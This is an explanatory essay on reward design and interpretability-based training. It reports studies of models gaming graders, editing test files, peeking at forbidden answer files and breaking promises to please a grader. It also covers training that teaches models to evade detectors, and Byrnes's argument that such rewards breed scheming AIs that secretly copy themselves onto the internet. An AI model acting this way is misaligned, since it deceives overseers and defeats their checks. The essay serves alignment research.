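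Paul Christiano's main reply was that planning may be too useful for developers to give up, so researchers need to learn how to get its benefits safely. He also thought Turner had blurred the difference between an evaluator in the world, which an agent can manipulate by acting, and one inside the agent. Fooling an internal evaluator doesn't require the agent to do anything dangerous, and Christiano saw no reason it would be easier in an open-ended domain. Turner answered that open-ended domains contain many more possible inputs. A position in a video game is unlikely to upset a human judge enough to produce an absurd score, but a real-world situation could play on the judge's deepest insecurities.

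Byrnes went further and said that human brains choose plans in more or less the way Turner warns against. He thought the argument really applied to simple, unchanging evaluators that face an enormous search. An evaluator that compared each plan with a billion graded patterns could lose a few of them and still work. He saw the same conflict in Turner's preferred design. If the programmer and the AI have different concepts of a diamond, an AI that truly wants diamonds will still do things that it sees as clever ways of making diamonds but that the programmer sees as exploiting a loophole.

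Shah and Byrnes seem right that every design needs a good concept of the goal. An agent that wants the wrong thing is no safer than one that games a score. But part of Turner's distinction still holds. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to distrust a plan that looks too good, because a plan that fools it will produce fewer diamonds, whereas an agent that wants a high rating has no such reason, because the error raises the rating. How much this distrust protects against bad plans depends on how well the agent can reflect on its own mistakes, and it gives no protection when the agent's concept of the goal is wrong.

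Byrnes's reply also leaves hand-written evaluators vulnerable. They meet all three of his conditions because they are simple, they never change, and a fast computer makes the search enormous. A short piece of code also can't detect that a plan is suspicious. By contrast, in his theory of the brain, the fixed rules depend on predictors that keep learning, and the brain tries out only a few thoughts at a time.

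### Do trained models seek their grader's approval?

Turner's argument does not settle what training does to an agent. Developers could use a score only to train an agent, hoping it will come to care about the task. Recent experiments have tested whether language models come to care about the score instead.

A high score alone doesn't show whether an agent was reasoning about the score. Reward hacking is the standard term for taking an unintended action that earns a high reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. In a well-known experiment, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The boat was reward hacking, although it had no concept of a reward. A model is reward-seeking without hacking if it could rig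 its tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

A reward-seeker and a model that wants to help behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards one behaviour while another party, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two:

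grader gap = how often the model does X when the grader wants X and users don't − how often it does X when users want X and the grader doesn't

It is essential to set the two parties against each other, because when the team taught models only what one party wanted, the models often assumed that everyone else wanted it too. The documents described preferences without showing an AI acting on them, so the models had no example to copy. The team left the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

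*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports results for OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its coding task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

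| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then noted that the grader would run tests and decided to make the promise and break it. The gap also widened with training on a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports.

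Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model more often followed the grader over users, leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices among those three changed comparatively little, so training hadn't just made the model more responsive to authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests but smaller and mixed on the other two.

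The same method detected the effects of training with a hand-written evaluator that had a loophole. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming problems with automated tests as the only reward, and both learned to edit the test files. On a choice between two ways of writing code, the grader gap averaged 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents didn't mention editing test files, so these models seem to have learned something broader than that one trick.

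The measurement isn't fully reliable. The team checked it on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the measurement identified the right party for all three models, but on three other tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, and safety training might have changed the result.

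vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but did not reproduce the effect. This is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models seek reward, but the result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup.

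Differences in training variety might also explain it. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at the start. Suppose a model practises for 100,000 episodes. A habit suited to one kind of task gets 10,000 episodes of practice if the episodes are split evenly among ten kinds, but only 100 if they are split among 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 100,000 episodes either way, so variety gives it an advantage over narrower habits.

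Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations have begun to turn this kind of reasoning into measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures make a trait more common during training, and tests it on real models. It predicts that more varied training, with computing power held fixed, favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. Loopholes add to the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models in four games with deliberate weaknesses, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward, and found that the models often learned to exploit these weaknesses without being told to.

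Developers usually try to prevent a model from learning the wrong goal by training it on more varied tasks, including some on which the wrong goal earns a low score. That works for a boat that has learned to circle, because a course with no points to collect would expose the habit. It may not work for a reward-seeker, which would try to work out what the new grader rewards and do that. Correcting its mistakes could teach it more about graders without changing its goal.

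## Small detectors as evaluators of internal states

Developers can score a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it works, as well as its answers. They usually score activations with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from those numbers whether a concept is present, such as a false claim or an attempt to cheat. The probe's output is a number, so developers can use it as a reward.

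### From labelled examples to a reward

To fit a probe for false claims, researchers collect true and false claims and label each one. They record the model's activations z at one layer as it processes each claim, then fit a formula such as this:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that the claim is false, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Each example adjusts the weights by the same rule as in the rat's salt predictor, with a target of 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one.

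Suppose the layer has only two activations, and the fitted values are w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. For a claim with activations (2, −1), w·z + b is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 0.82. For a claim with activations (0, 1), w·z + b is −0.5, so p is 0.38. If the reward is 1 − p, the model gets 0.18 for the first claim and 0.62 for the second. A developer who already has a reward for the task can subtract a multiple of p from it.

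A simpler method takes the average activations of texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. The result is a direction, and a text's score is how far its activations extend along that direction.

Unlike a hand-written evaluator, a probe learns its weights from labelled examples, so it also picks up the labeller's mistakes. People still choose the layer and the formula. In other respects, a probe resembles Shannon's chess formula. It may have a few thousand weights, compared with billions in the model, and they stay fixed unless someone fits them again. A probe for false legal claims relies entirely on the model's knowledge of law, so it can only detect what the model's activations already reveal.

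### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, using about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

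Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, can check such answers by searching the web, but having it check every answer during training would be very expensive. The team had it label a set of answers once, then fitted four probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

| Probe | What it estimates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Which words form a checkable claim | Monitoring |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false | Monitoring |
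| Retraction | Whether Gemma has properly withdrawn a false claim | Reward |
| Correction | Whether Gemma has replaced a false claim with a true one | Reward |

When the classification probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma in a separate conversation to keep, withdraw or correct it. The reward is the score from the retraction or correction probe, multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and relevance, so an illegible correction gets little reward even if its probe score is high. Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team adjusted the rewards to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 withdrawals.

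The reward probes score the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text, not those of the model being trained. The frozen copy always produces the same activations for the same text, so the reward depends only on what the trained model writes. This avoids the re-encoding problem of the two sugar robots.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For each flagged claim, it generated 32 possible responses and used the reward probes to choose one. For every 100 false claims the original Gemma made, the trained model made about 10 fewer without any help. Inserting corrections and withdrawals into the answer as the model wrote it prevented about 35 more, apparently by making the model more cautious in the rest of the answer. The system successfully corrected or withdrew another 13, which left 42.

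Much of this improvement didn't require training. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when the team gave it the monitoring probes and inserted its corrections. In the full system, about 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but they flagged only 56% of all false claims.

The trained model reduced its errors while making about as many checkable claims as the original. Without the inserted corrections, it made 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Its results on standard benchmarks were similar, and Gemini chose its answers over the original's 50.9% of the time.

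Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the grader for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. The probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less. When choosing from 256 responses, the probes also picked a successful one nearly 15 percentage points more often than the original Gemma did by rating its own corrections from 1 to 10, so Gemma's activations contained information about quality that its written ratings didn't reflect.

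After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy. The main reservation is that Gemini both labelled the training data and measured the results. The team checked samples by hand, but a consistent Gemini error could have affected both.

### Replacing a slow test

Probes can also stand in for an exact but slow test. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write practice problems for another model, the solver. They counted a mathematics or coding problem as useful if the solver got it right one, two or three times in eight attempts. For realistic software tasks, a single attempt can take tens of minutes, so running the solver on every candidate problem during training would be impractical.

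The team ran the solver on one batch of problems and fitted a probe to predict which ones were useful. As in Prasad and colleagues' system, the probe scores the activations of a frozen copy of the problem-writing model. An invalid problem gets a fixed penalty, and a valid one gets w·z + b, the probe's score before conversion to a probability.

The share of useful coding puzzles rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for one solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a larger one. Wolf and colleagues measured these shares by running the solvers, so the gains don't depend on the probe's scores. But a model trained on a single fixed probe tended to keep writing about the same topic. The team reduced this repetition by fitting several probes and using the lowest of their scores. The number of useful problems was still 86% higher than with the untrained model.

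They also found that an accurate probe can be a poor reward. If the probe gives nearly the same score to every problem the model currently writes, the model has almost nothing to learn from. They therefore measured how much each probe's rewards varied before choosing one for training.

### Training against cheating and harmful answers

Prasad and colleagues rewarded good corrections, but developers may also want to penalise signs of bad behaviour. Training a model on a detector's scores can teach it to evade the detector. Two papers from November 2026 tested when such training removes the behaviour and whether the detector still works afterwards.

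Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which it combines given numbers to reach a target. The instructions give a range that contains the target, and the exact number is in a file that the model is not allowed to open. The target is always the lowest number in the range, so the model can learn to succeed honestly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it opened the file in about 15% of attempts at first and in all of them within ten updates.

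The team then subtracted a probe's score from the reward, measuring each attempt's score against the average for its group of 32. At full strength, the penalty took away 0.4 points for every standard deviation above the average and added 0.4 for every one below. Peeking nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and honest solutions eventually reached 96–98%. Discarding every attempt that peeked was less reliable and worked in only one of three runs.

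The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that also came with a forbidden answer file, although the model had no training on them. The original model peeked at the file on 30% of these puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the arithmetic game, it peeked on 99% and solved 1% honestly. After training with a probe, it peeked on no more than 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly.

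In another experiment, the reward consisted only of the detector's harmfulness score and a term that kept the model close to its original behaviour. The team compared two ways of using a detector in training. One differentiates through the detector and adjusts the network directly to lower the detector's output. The other uses the score only as a reward, which makes low-scoring answers more likely.

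| Task | How training used the detector | Unwanted behaviour | Original detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game | Differentiated through it | 15% → nearly 0 | 98% → 57% |
| Arithmetic game | Reward only | 15% → nearly 0 | 98% → 87–90% |
| Harmful requests, Mistral-7B | Differentiated through it | 0.70 → 0.16 | 0.87 → 0.64 |
| Harmful requests, Mistral-7B | Reward only, from a frozen copy | 0.70 → 0.01 | 0.87 → 0.84 |

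For the arithmetic game, the last column gives the detector's accuracy (guessing would score 50%). For harmful requests, it gives the chance that the detector ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one (guessing would score 0.5). The two harmfulness methods also used different detectors, but another test supports the same explanation. When the team kept the same training method and added differentiation through a fixed probe, the original probe's score on Mistral fell from 0.82 to 0.67.

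A newly fitted probe usually recovered the lost accuracy. It reached 97–98% on the arithmetic game and 0.84–0.86 on harmfulness, even where the original had failed. This helps developers who can collect fresh labels, but not those who keep relying on the old probe.

Models trained with the frozen copy became less harmful, but they also refused 14–20% of safe requests that superficially resembled dangerous ones, compared with 2–10% for those trained by differentiating through a probe. With much longer training, their answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the detector scored as harmless.

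### Penalising what a decision depends on

Sometimes no individual answer looks bad enough to penalise. After developers trained OLMo 3, an open language model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it became much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Yet a language model that judged the training pairs found signs of such sycophancy in fewer than 1% of them, and removing suspicious pairs barely reduced the behaviour.

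Fel and colleagues instead penalised the model for letting its preference between two answers depend on sycophancy. They calculated the direction v from the average activations of sycophantic and other answers, then added this penalty:

penalty = (⟨∇s(z), v⟩ × ⟨z, v⟩)²

Here, s measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. The first factor is how much s changes as the activations move along v, and the second is how far the activations extend along v. If s rises by 3 for each unit and the activations extend 2 units, the penalty is (3 × 2)² = 36. If s doesn't change along v, the penalty is 0, even if the model can recognise sycophancy. Similarly, a program that screens job applications could recognise an applicant's gender without using it in the decision.

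With this penalty, OLMo 3 gained nearly all the benefits of the training while its sycophancy stayed close to the earlier level. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the original detector's score fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a newly fitted probe had a perfect score.

Results for image classifiers were less reassuring. In one test, every training picture of a waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land, so a network could learn the background instead of the bird. Penalizing the background direction raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. Some penalties left the original background detector almost perfect, but with those that gave the highest accuracy, neither the original detector nor a newly fitted one could reliably identify the background. That is harmless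 in a bird classifier, but developers who penalized deception would still want to be able to detect it afterwards.

The choice of direction mattered more than the penalty when the network's activations were fixed. The difference between average activations gave about 90% accuracy, while the direction from a fitted probe gave about 80%. The best direction for detecting a concept therefore isn't necessarily the best one for training.

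### Design choices that reduced reward hacking

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested harder conditions. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with loopholes and compared probes with language models that judged its answers. In the coding task, the model could overwrite the tests that graded it. In medical conversations, it could earn half a point by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in short biographies, it could earn more by adding false claims.

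Simply penalising flagged code did little, and the model still learned to cheat in most runs. The team then simulated detectors that made mistakes at random. In their coding task, a successful cheat earns 3.5 points, or 0.5 after a 3-point penalty. If the detector is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy stopped cheating at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. A real detector repeats its errors, so its accuracy before training may not reliably predict how well it works during training.

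Training on easier problems reduced the share of unmonitored runs that learned to cheat from 100% to 60%, presumably because honest solutions earned rewards more often. Stronger judges remained more reliable during training, although they had scored about the same as weaker ones beforehand. Larger penalties prevented more cheating but also made the probe less reliable.

The team could avoid that loss of reliability by dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, though some runs still learned to cheat. They also fitted a probe to examples of cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe, it prevented cheating and remained reliable. In new runs with the training data in a different order, it still suppressed cheating but became less reliable.

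Combining easier problems, more sensitive detectors and either stronger judges or dropped answers reduced cheating in medical conversations to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The reduction was 22.4 percentage points with a probe and 23.2 with a judge. For biographies, cheating fell by 86.2 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe. The probe had detected 68% of false claims in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat.

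These results seem to conflict with those of Fel and colleagues, whose probe remained fairly reliable when they used it only as a reward. Task difficulty may explain some of the difference. Qwen3-4B could initially solve only about 20% of the standard coding problems, while the arithmetic game had an honest strategy that was easy to learn. Wong and colleagues' probe was also trained on examples from outside the coding task. A probe may therefore be unsafe to use in training even if training doesn't differentiate through it.

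### The argument for keeping detectors out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to such methods years before these experiments. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that penalising a detector's output encourages both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's output and use interpretability tools only to examine how the model produced it.

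One concern is that developers who train on a probe may lose their best way of finding out whether the model is deceptive. If a probe stops detecting deception, they have some reason to believe the model has stopped deceiving, but much less reason if they trained on that probe.

Byrnes accepts this argument for today's language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) says that straightforward versions of such training are almost certainly a very bad idea, unless interpretability one day becomes thorough enough to detect every bad thought. But he thinks the human brain uses a version without this obvious flaw.

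### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes's example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward function must respond to something in its learned world model. In his theory, this doesn't ruin the reward signal because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. People can expect something without wanting it, and vice versa.

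As a simplification, he treats desires as a weighted sum of beliefs:

score = d₁b₁ + d₂b₂ + …

The values b represent the current thought, and the weights d determine how good or bad each part of it seems. Suppose b₁ is 1 when someone believes that a friend is hurt. A detector responds to b₁ by lowering the reward, and learning from that reward makes d₁ more negative, so the person comes to dislike the friend being hurt. Prediction errors shape how the brain computes b₁, and rewards don't directly change it. If the belief stopped matching the friend's condition, prediction errors would tend to correct it.

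A detector affects the reward, but the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs the detector measures, which Byrnes summarises as "The loop doesn't close." In a language model, by contrast, reinforcement learning can change the weights behind both.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a footnote conceding that he had oversimplified. Suppose an agent's world model already includes two ways to deceive someone, and a detector would catch only one. If the agent tries the other, it avoids the penalty and learns to do it more often. A partial version of a deceptive plan might also earn some reward and lead the agent towards the full plan. Byrnes maintains that rewards wouldn't directly create such a plan if the agent had never thought of it. He therefore still considers this design much less obviously doomed than training a language model on its own activations.

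The concession matters because separating beliefs from desires protects what the detector measures but doesn't correct its mistakes, which a planner can still find.

One reader asked whether the brain's detector might be very robust, since understanding other people's feelings is useful for many purposes. Byrnes doubts it, because he thinks people can develop habits of attention that keep an overwhelming social reaction from starting, while still understanding that the other person is angry. Their beliefs stay accurate but become less connected to their desires.

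Another reader suggested applying rewards from interpretability only to the parts of a neural network that hold its desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such separate parts, or whether developers could create them without making the model worse. Prasad and colleagues' frozen copy provides some of the same protection, because rewards can't change the network that the probe reads. A probe fitted to the activations of the model in training could still become unreliable, because rewards do change that model.

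### The case for doing the research

In February 2026, critics faulted Goodfire for using the forbidden technique. One person who replied to the post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* agreed that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards would make alignment harder, and called for a theory to distinguish them from the good ones. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, a co-author of Wong and colleagues' paper, argued for experiments.

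Nanda starts from the premise that all training optimises a stand-in for what developers want. Developers already train on a model's behaviour, which is an imperfect measure, so he sees no fundamental reason to rule out training on its activations in advance. Some goals may be easier to specify using activations, such as having a model behave well for the right reasons rather than because someone is watching. He also points out that the reward models developers have long used to predict human preferences are close to being probes on a network's last layer.

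He expects training to take the easiest route, so a detector doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as breaking it is harder than learning the intended behaviour. This fits the contrast between the arithmetic game and the hard coding problems. The argument is less reassuring for tasks where good behaviour is difficult or resource-intensive, and developers may need the most help with those tasks.

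Fel and colleagues later ran experiments that answered some of Nanda's open questions for small models. A newly fitted probe could usually recover the concept after training, and the original probe worked better when training didn't differentiate through it. Nanda had also worried that repeatedly refitting a probe during training would make a model harder to probe. In the harmfulness experiments, differentiating through a probe damaged the original probe about equally whether or not the team kept refitting it. A new probe still worked after 50 updates, but that is too few to settle the question for a large training run.

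Critics replied to Nanda that the important thing is to have a detector that developers never train on. One feared that companies would adopt any technique that appeared to solve reward hacking without checking that their other detectors still worked. Nanda thought companies were unlikely to adopt the technique soon because it would complicate their training systems, but another commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days at most. Nanda also questioned how much there was to lose, since he didn't yet trust any lie detector based on a model's activations.

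Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools would have to use little compute, while the testing tools could be slow and thorough because developers would use them only before release. Goodfire concedes that naive training on a probe makes the probe less effective, and that the two sets of tools may rest on some of the same assumptions about how models represent concepts.

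Wong and colleagues found shared weaknesses of this sort among language-model judges. In three runs that trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Probes and more thorough tools may have less in common than four language models do, but developers would need to measure that before relying on one to check the other.

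## Scoring thoughts for an open-ended goal

Developers might want an agent to care about other people's welfare even when nobody is checking on it, but nearly every reward function in use scores only what an agent does or what happens in the world afterwards. Steven Byrnes calls these behaviourist rewards, after the psychologists who studied behaviour and disregarded thoughts and feelings. Examples include a point for winning a game and a learned model's rating of a chatbot's answer. A penalty based on a probe of the agent's activations is not behaviourist, because it depends on what happens inside the agent.

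Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that such rewards will eventually produce capable agents that scheme, meaning they pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm.

### Thefts that nobody notices

A behaviourist reward can punish only detected thefts. If an agent steals 100 times while it is learning and its owner notices 80 of the thefts, those 80 score −10 each. The other 20 pass for honest purchases and score 1 each.

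The agent could learn either that theft is bad or that theft is bad when the owner will notice. If its value function gives every theft the same forecast, the best it can do is the average, −7.8, which is 2.2 points too high for the thefts the owner notices and 8.8 too low for the rest. A value function that can distinguish the two kinds forecasts −10 and 1 and makes no errors. Because the agent learns from errors, training favours learning that theft is bad when the owner will notice. If the owner noticed 99 thefts out of 100, large errors would be rarer, but they would still favour that lesson.

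Byrnes expects this lesson to extend to much bigger crimes. His standard example is an AI in a laboratory that would want to secretly copy itself onto the internet. The copy could gather money and power and use them for almost anything the original wanted, such as buying it more computing power to win video games or hiring ghostwriters to produce an impressive scientific paper. Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because training often fails to find the highest-scoring strategy. He predicts only that the AI would copy itself if it got the chance, not that it will get one.

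### Would better supervision help?

Byrnes doubts that penalising an agent for taking fake opportunities to steal or escape would change what it wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot left the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner would leave, because punishment taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him wanting to get out. The comparison is a little unfair, since the prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him. An agent that had never gained anything by breaking a rule might not come to want to break one. But developers would then have to catch every breach from the start, including borderline ones such as flattering the owner or leaving out an awkward fact.

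Training might also favour simple lessons, and "don't steal" is simpler than "don't steal if the owner will notice". But Byrnes points out that agents already learn such exceptions. An agent playing Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue, because the exception improves its forecasts.

Rohin Shah made two stronger objections in the comments on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. The first was that if developers score an agent's work after an hour, training can't reward a theft that brings no benefit until next year, so it gives the agent no reason to seek long-term power. Byrnes answered that people plan much further ahead than the experience that shaped them, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. This shows that short-term rewards can produce long-term plans, but not that they usually will, and Shah thought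 the evidence supported "this might happen" rather than certain doom. Another commenter expected developers to wait longer before scoring anyway, because many of the most valuable jobs take a long time and can't easily be scored in pieces.

Shah's second objection was that AI assistants could help supervise the agent and improve as it improves. Byrnes had dismissed this because the assistants would make mistakes. Shah replied that they only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He also complained that Byrnes was treating hostile AIs as perfect and helpful ones as flawed. Byrnes accepted part of this and rewrote the passage.

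Shah's standard seems right for behaviour under supervision. If the owner in the example missed 20 thefts in 100 at random, the agent couldn't predict which ones. Every theft would have an expected score of −7.8, so the agent would have no reason to steal. This may be why Wong and colleagues' simulated detectors, whose mistakes were random, worked so well. But an agent deterred by random checks would still steal if it became certain that nobody was checking. Byrnes worries about this case. He compares the agent to a small child who loves being high up on a climbing frame and says he'd like to go to space. Adults can hardly stop him from wanting to go, even though they can easily stop him from going.

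Scoring thoughts doesn't automatically solve the problem. One reader pointed out that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it could learn to hide a theft. Byrnes partly agreed. He thinks curiosity makes an agent more dangerous, even though it rewards something inside the agent. His case for scoring thoughts therefore rests on human kindness, an example where it seems to work.

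### The button that hurts aliens

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being that hates aliens, offers him a button. Pressing it will put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him, and will save 100,000 people from catching HIV. He presses it, and Omega returns every day with a worse deal. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

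An agent with behaviourist rewards could drift the other way. Each time it gained by doing something slightly wrong, the next wrong would become more attractive. Byrnes thinks he differs from such an agent because pressing the button does have a consequence for him. He knows the aliens will suffer, and thinking about it triggers a penalty in his brain as real as the one for stubbing his toe. The agent in the laboratory gets such a penalty only if someone catches it.

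This is only one person's belief about what he would do, but it gives a designer a clear target. The code has to penalise the thought of suffering even when the agent will never see it and the creatures are unlike any it has met.

### From faces to sympathy

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes an explanation of sympathy that starts with fixed brainstem circuits that respond to crude signs of a person, such as a face, a voice, a way of walking or a soft touch. These circuits switch on a signal that means roughly "I'm thinking of a person". As with the hidden spider, predictors later let the thought of an absent friend switch the signal on, and they don't update while the friend is away.

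The brain also needs to tell what the other person is feeling. Byrnes thinks it uses predictors that have learned to recognise the observer's own feelings. Suppose a colleague, Zoe, walks in looking miserable. The signal for a person makes the observer's brain stop attending to its own body for a fraction of a second, so any activity related to feelings then is about Zoe. A predictor that learned from the observer's own displeasure now forecasts displeasure. Because the signal for a person is on, the fixed circuit can treat this forecast as Zoe's feeling.

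This works for feelings because the innate circuits already have signals for them. But a fixed rule can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, since nothing in the rule represents saxophones.

Two more settings turn Zoe's feeling into a reward. One records whether she seems like a friend or an enemy, and the other how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes links to a brief jump in bodily arousal. He gives no formula, but his description amounts roughly to this:

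reward = friendliness × importance × how the other person seems to feel

Friendliness runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. With some invented numbers, the rule gives these results:

| Thought | Friendliness | Importance | Seems to feel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend is in pain | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| A stranger in the news is in pain | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.04 |
| A hated rival is in pain | −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | +0.40 |

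*Social drives 1* calls the first two cases Sympathy Reward and the third Schadenfreude Reward. Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends to be happy, and Byrnes thinks it also underlies much of morality. When someone considers a principle such as "nobody should have to suffer", the thoughts that come up trigger the same circuit, which is part of why the principle seems right.

### Approval and pride

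The same circuit can make people want others to like them. It responds most strongly when someone looks you in the eye or calls your name, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. So you learn that it feels good when people feel good about you. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) calls this Approval Reward. With an enemy, the sign flips again, which produces an urge to pick fights.

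Since thoughts can trigger the reward, people don't have to wait for real approval. Someone whose friends admire baggy jeans can put on a pair and get a small reward from imagining their reaction. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing, and he thinks pride comes from it. Over time, these rewards shape what people consider their real selves. If your friends admire readers and laugh at solitary walkers, you may come to see reading as what you truly want and walking as a bad habit, or the other way round if their tastes are reversed.

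Byrnes is interested in pride as a model for AI because it rewards what someone is doing now. An agent that wants people to admire it next year might lie to them or manipulate them, but one that is proud of being honest dislikes lying even while it does so. Like the rating for "the humans will remain in control", pride can count against a plan regardless of its final result.

Approval Reward seems to have some effect even when nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to being nervous while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, even though you know it can't get out. But he expects the effect to be small in such cases, and he also sees reasons why people would break a rule once they are sure of getting away with it.

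### How sympathy fails

In the invented formula, a person can escape the unpleasant reward for a friend's pain without helping the friend. *Social drives 1* lists five ways:

- think about something else;
- stop seeing the friend as a person;
- start seeing the friend as an enemy;
- decide that the friend doesn't matter much;
- believe that the friend is really doing fine.

These can happen by accident, but sympathy also gives people a motive for them. Someone who can't bear a friend's suffering may look away, or find a reason why the friend deserves it. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking. He thinks Approval Reward is part of the explanation, because people like to think of themselves as compassionate. Anxiety, which makes it hard to stop thinking about a problem, may be another part.

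The psychologists Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues report in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that hostile emotions towards a group can lead people to dehumanise its members. In Byrnes's terms, a change in the friend-or-enemy setting may also make it easier to switch off the signal for a person.

The circuit can also respond to things that don't need help. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers tried to protect. Even when sympathy responds to the right people, it rewards their pleasure regardless of their wishes. On its own, it would favour slipping a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually prevents this, because most people would be ashamed to do it. But the desire for approval also leads people to hide problems to avoid blame and to tell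 others what they want to hear, and it leads the powerful to surround themselves with flatterers.

Byrnes thinks that one type of sociopath has unusually low arousal. In the formula, this would keep importance near zero and make both social rewards very weak, but leave hunger and other drives at normal strength. *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* (Byrnes, 2025) adds that such people may still seek dominance, which he attributes to a different drive.

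### Is the theory right?

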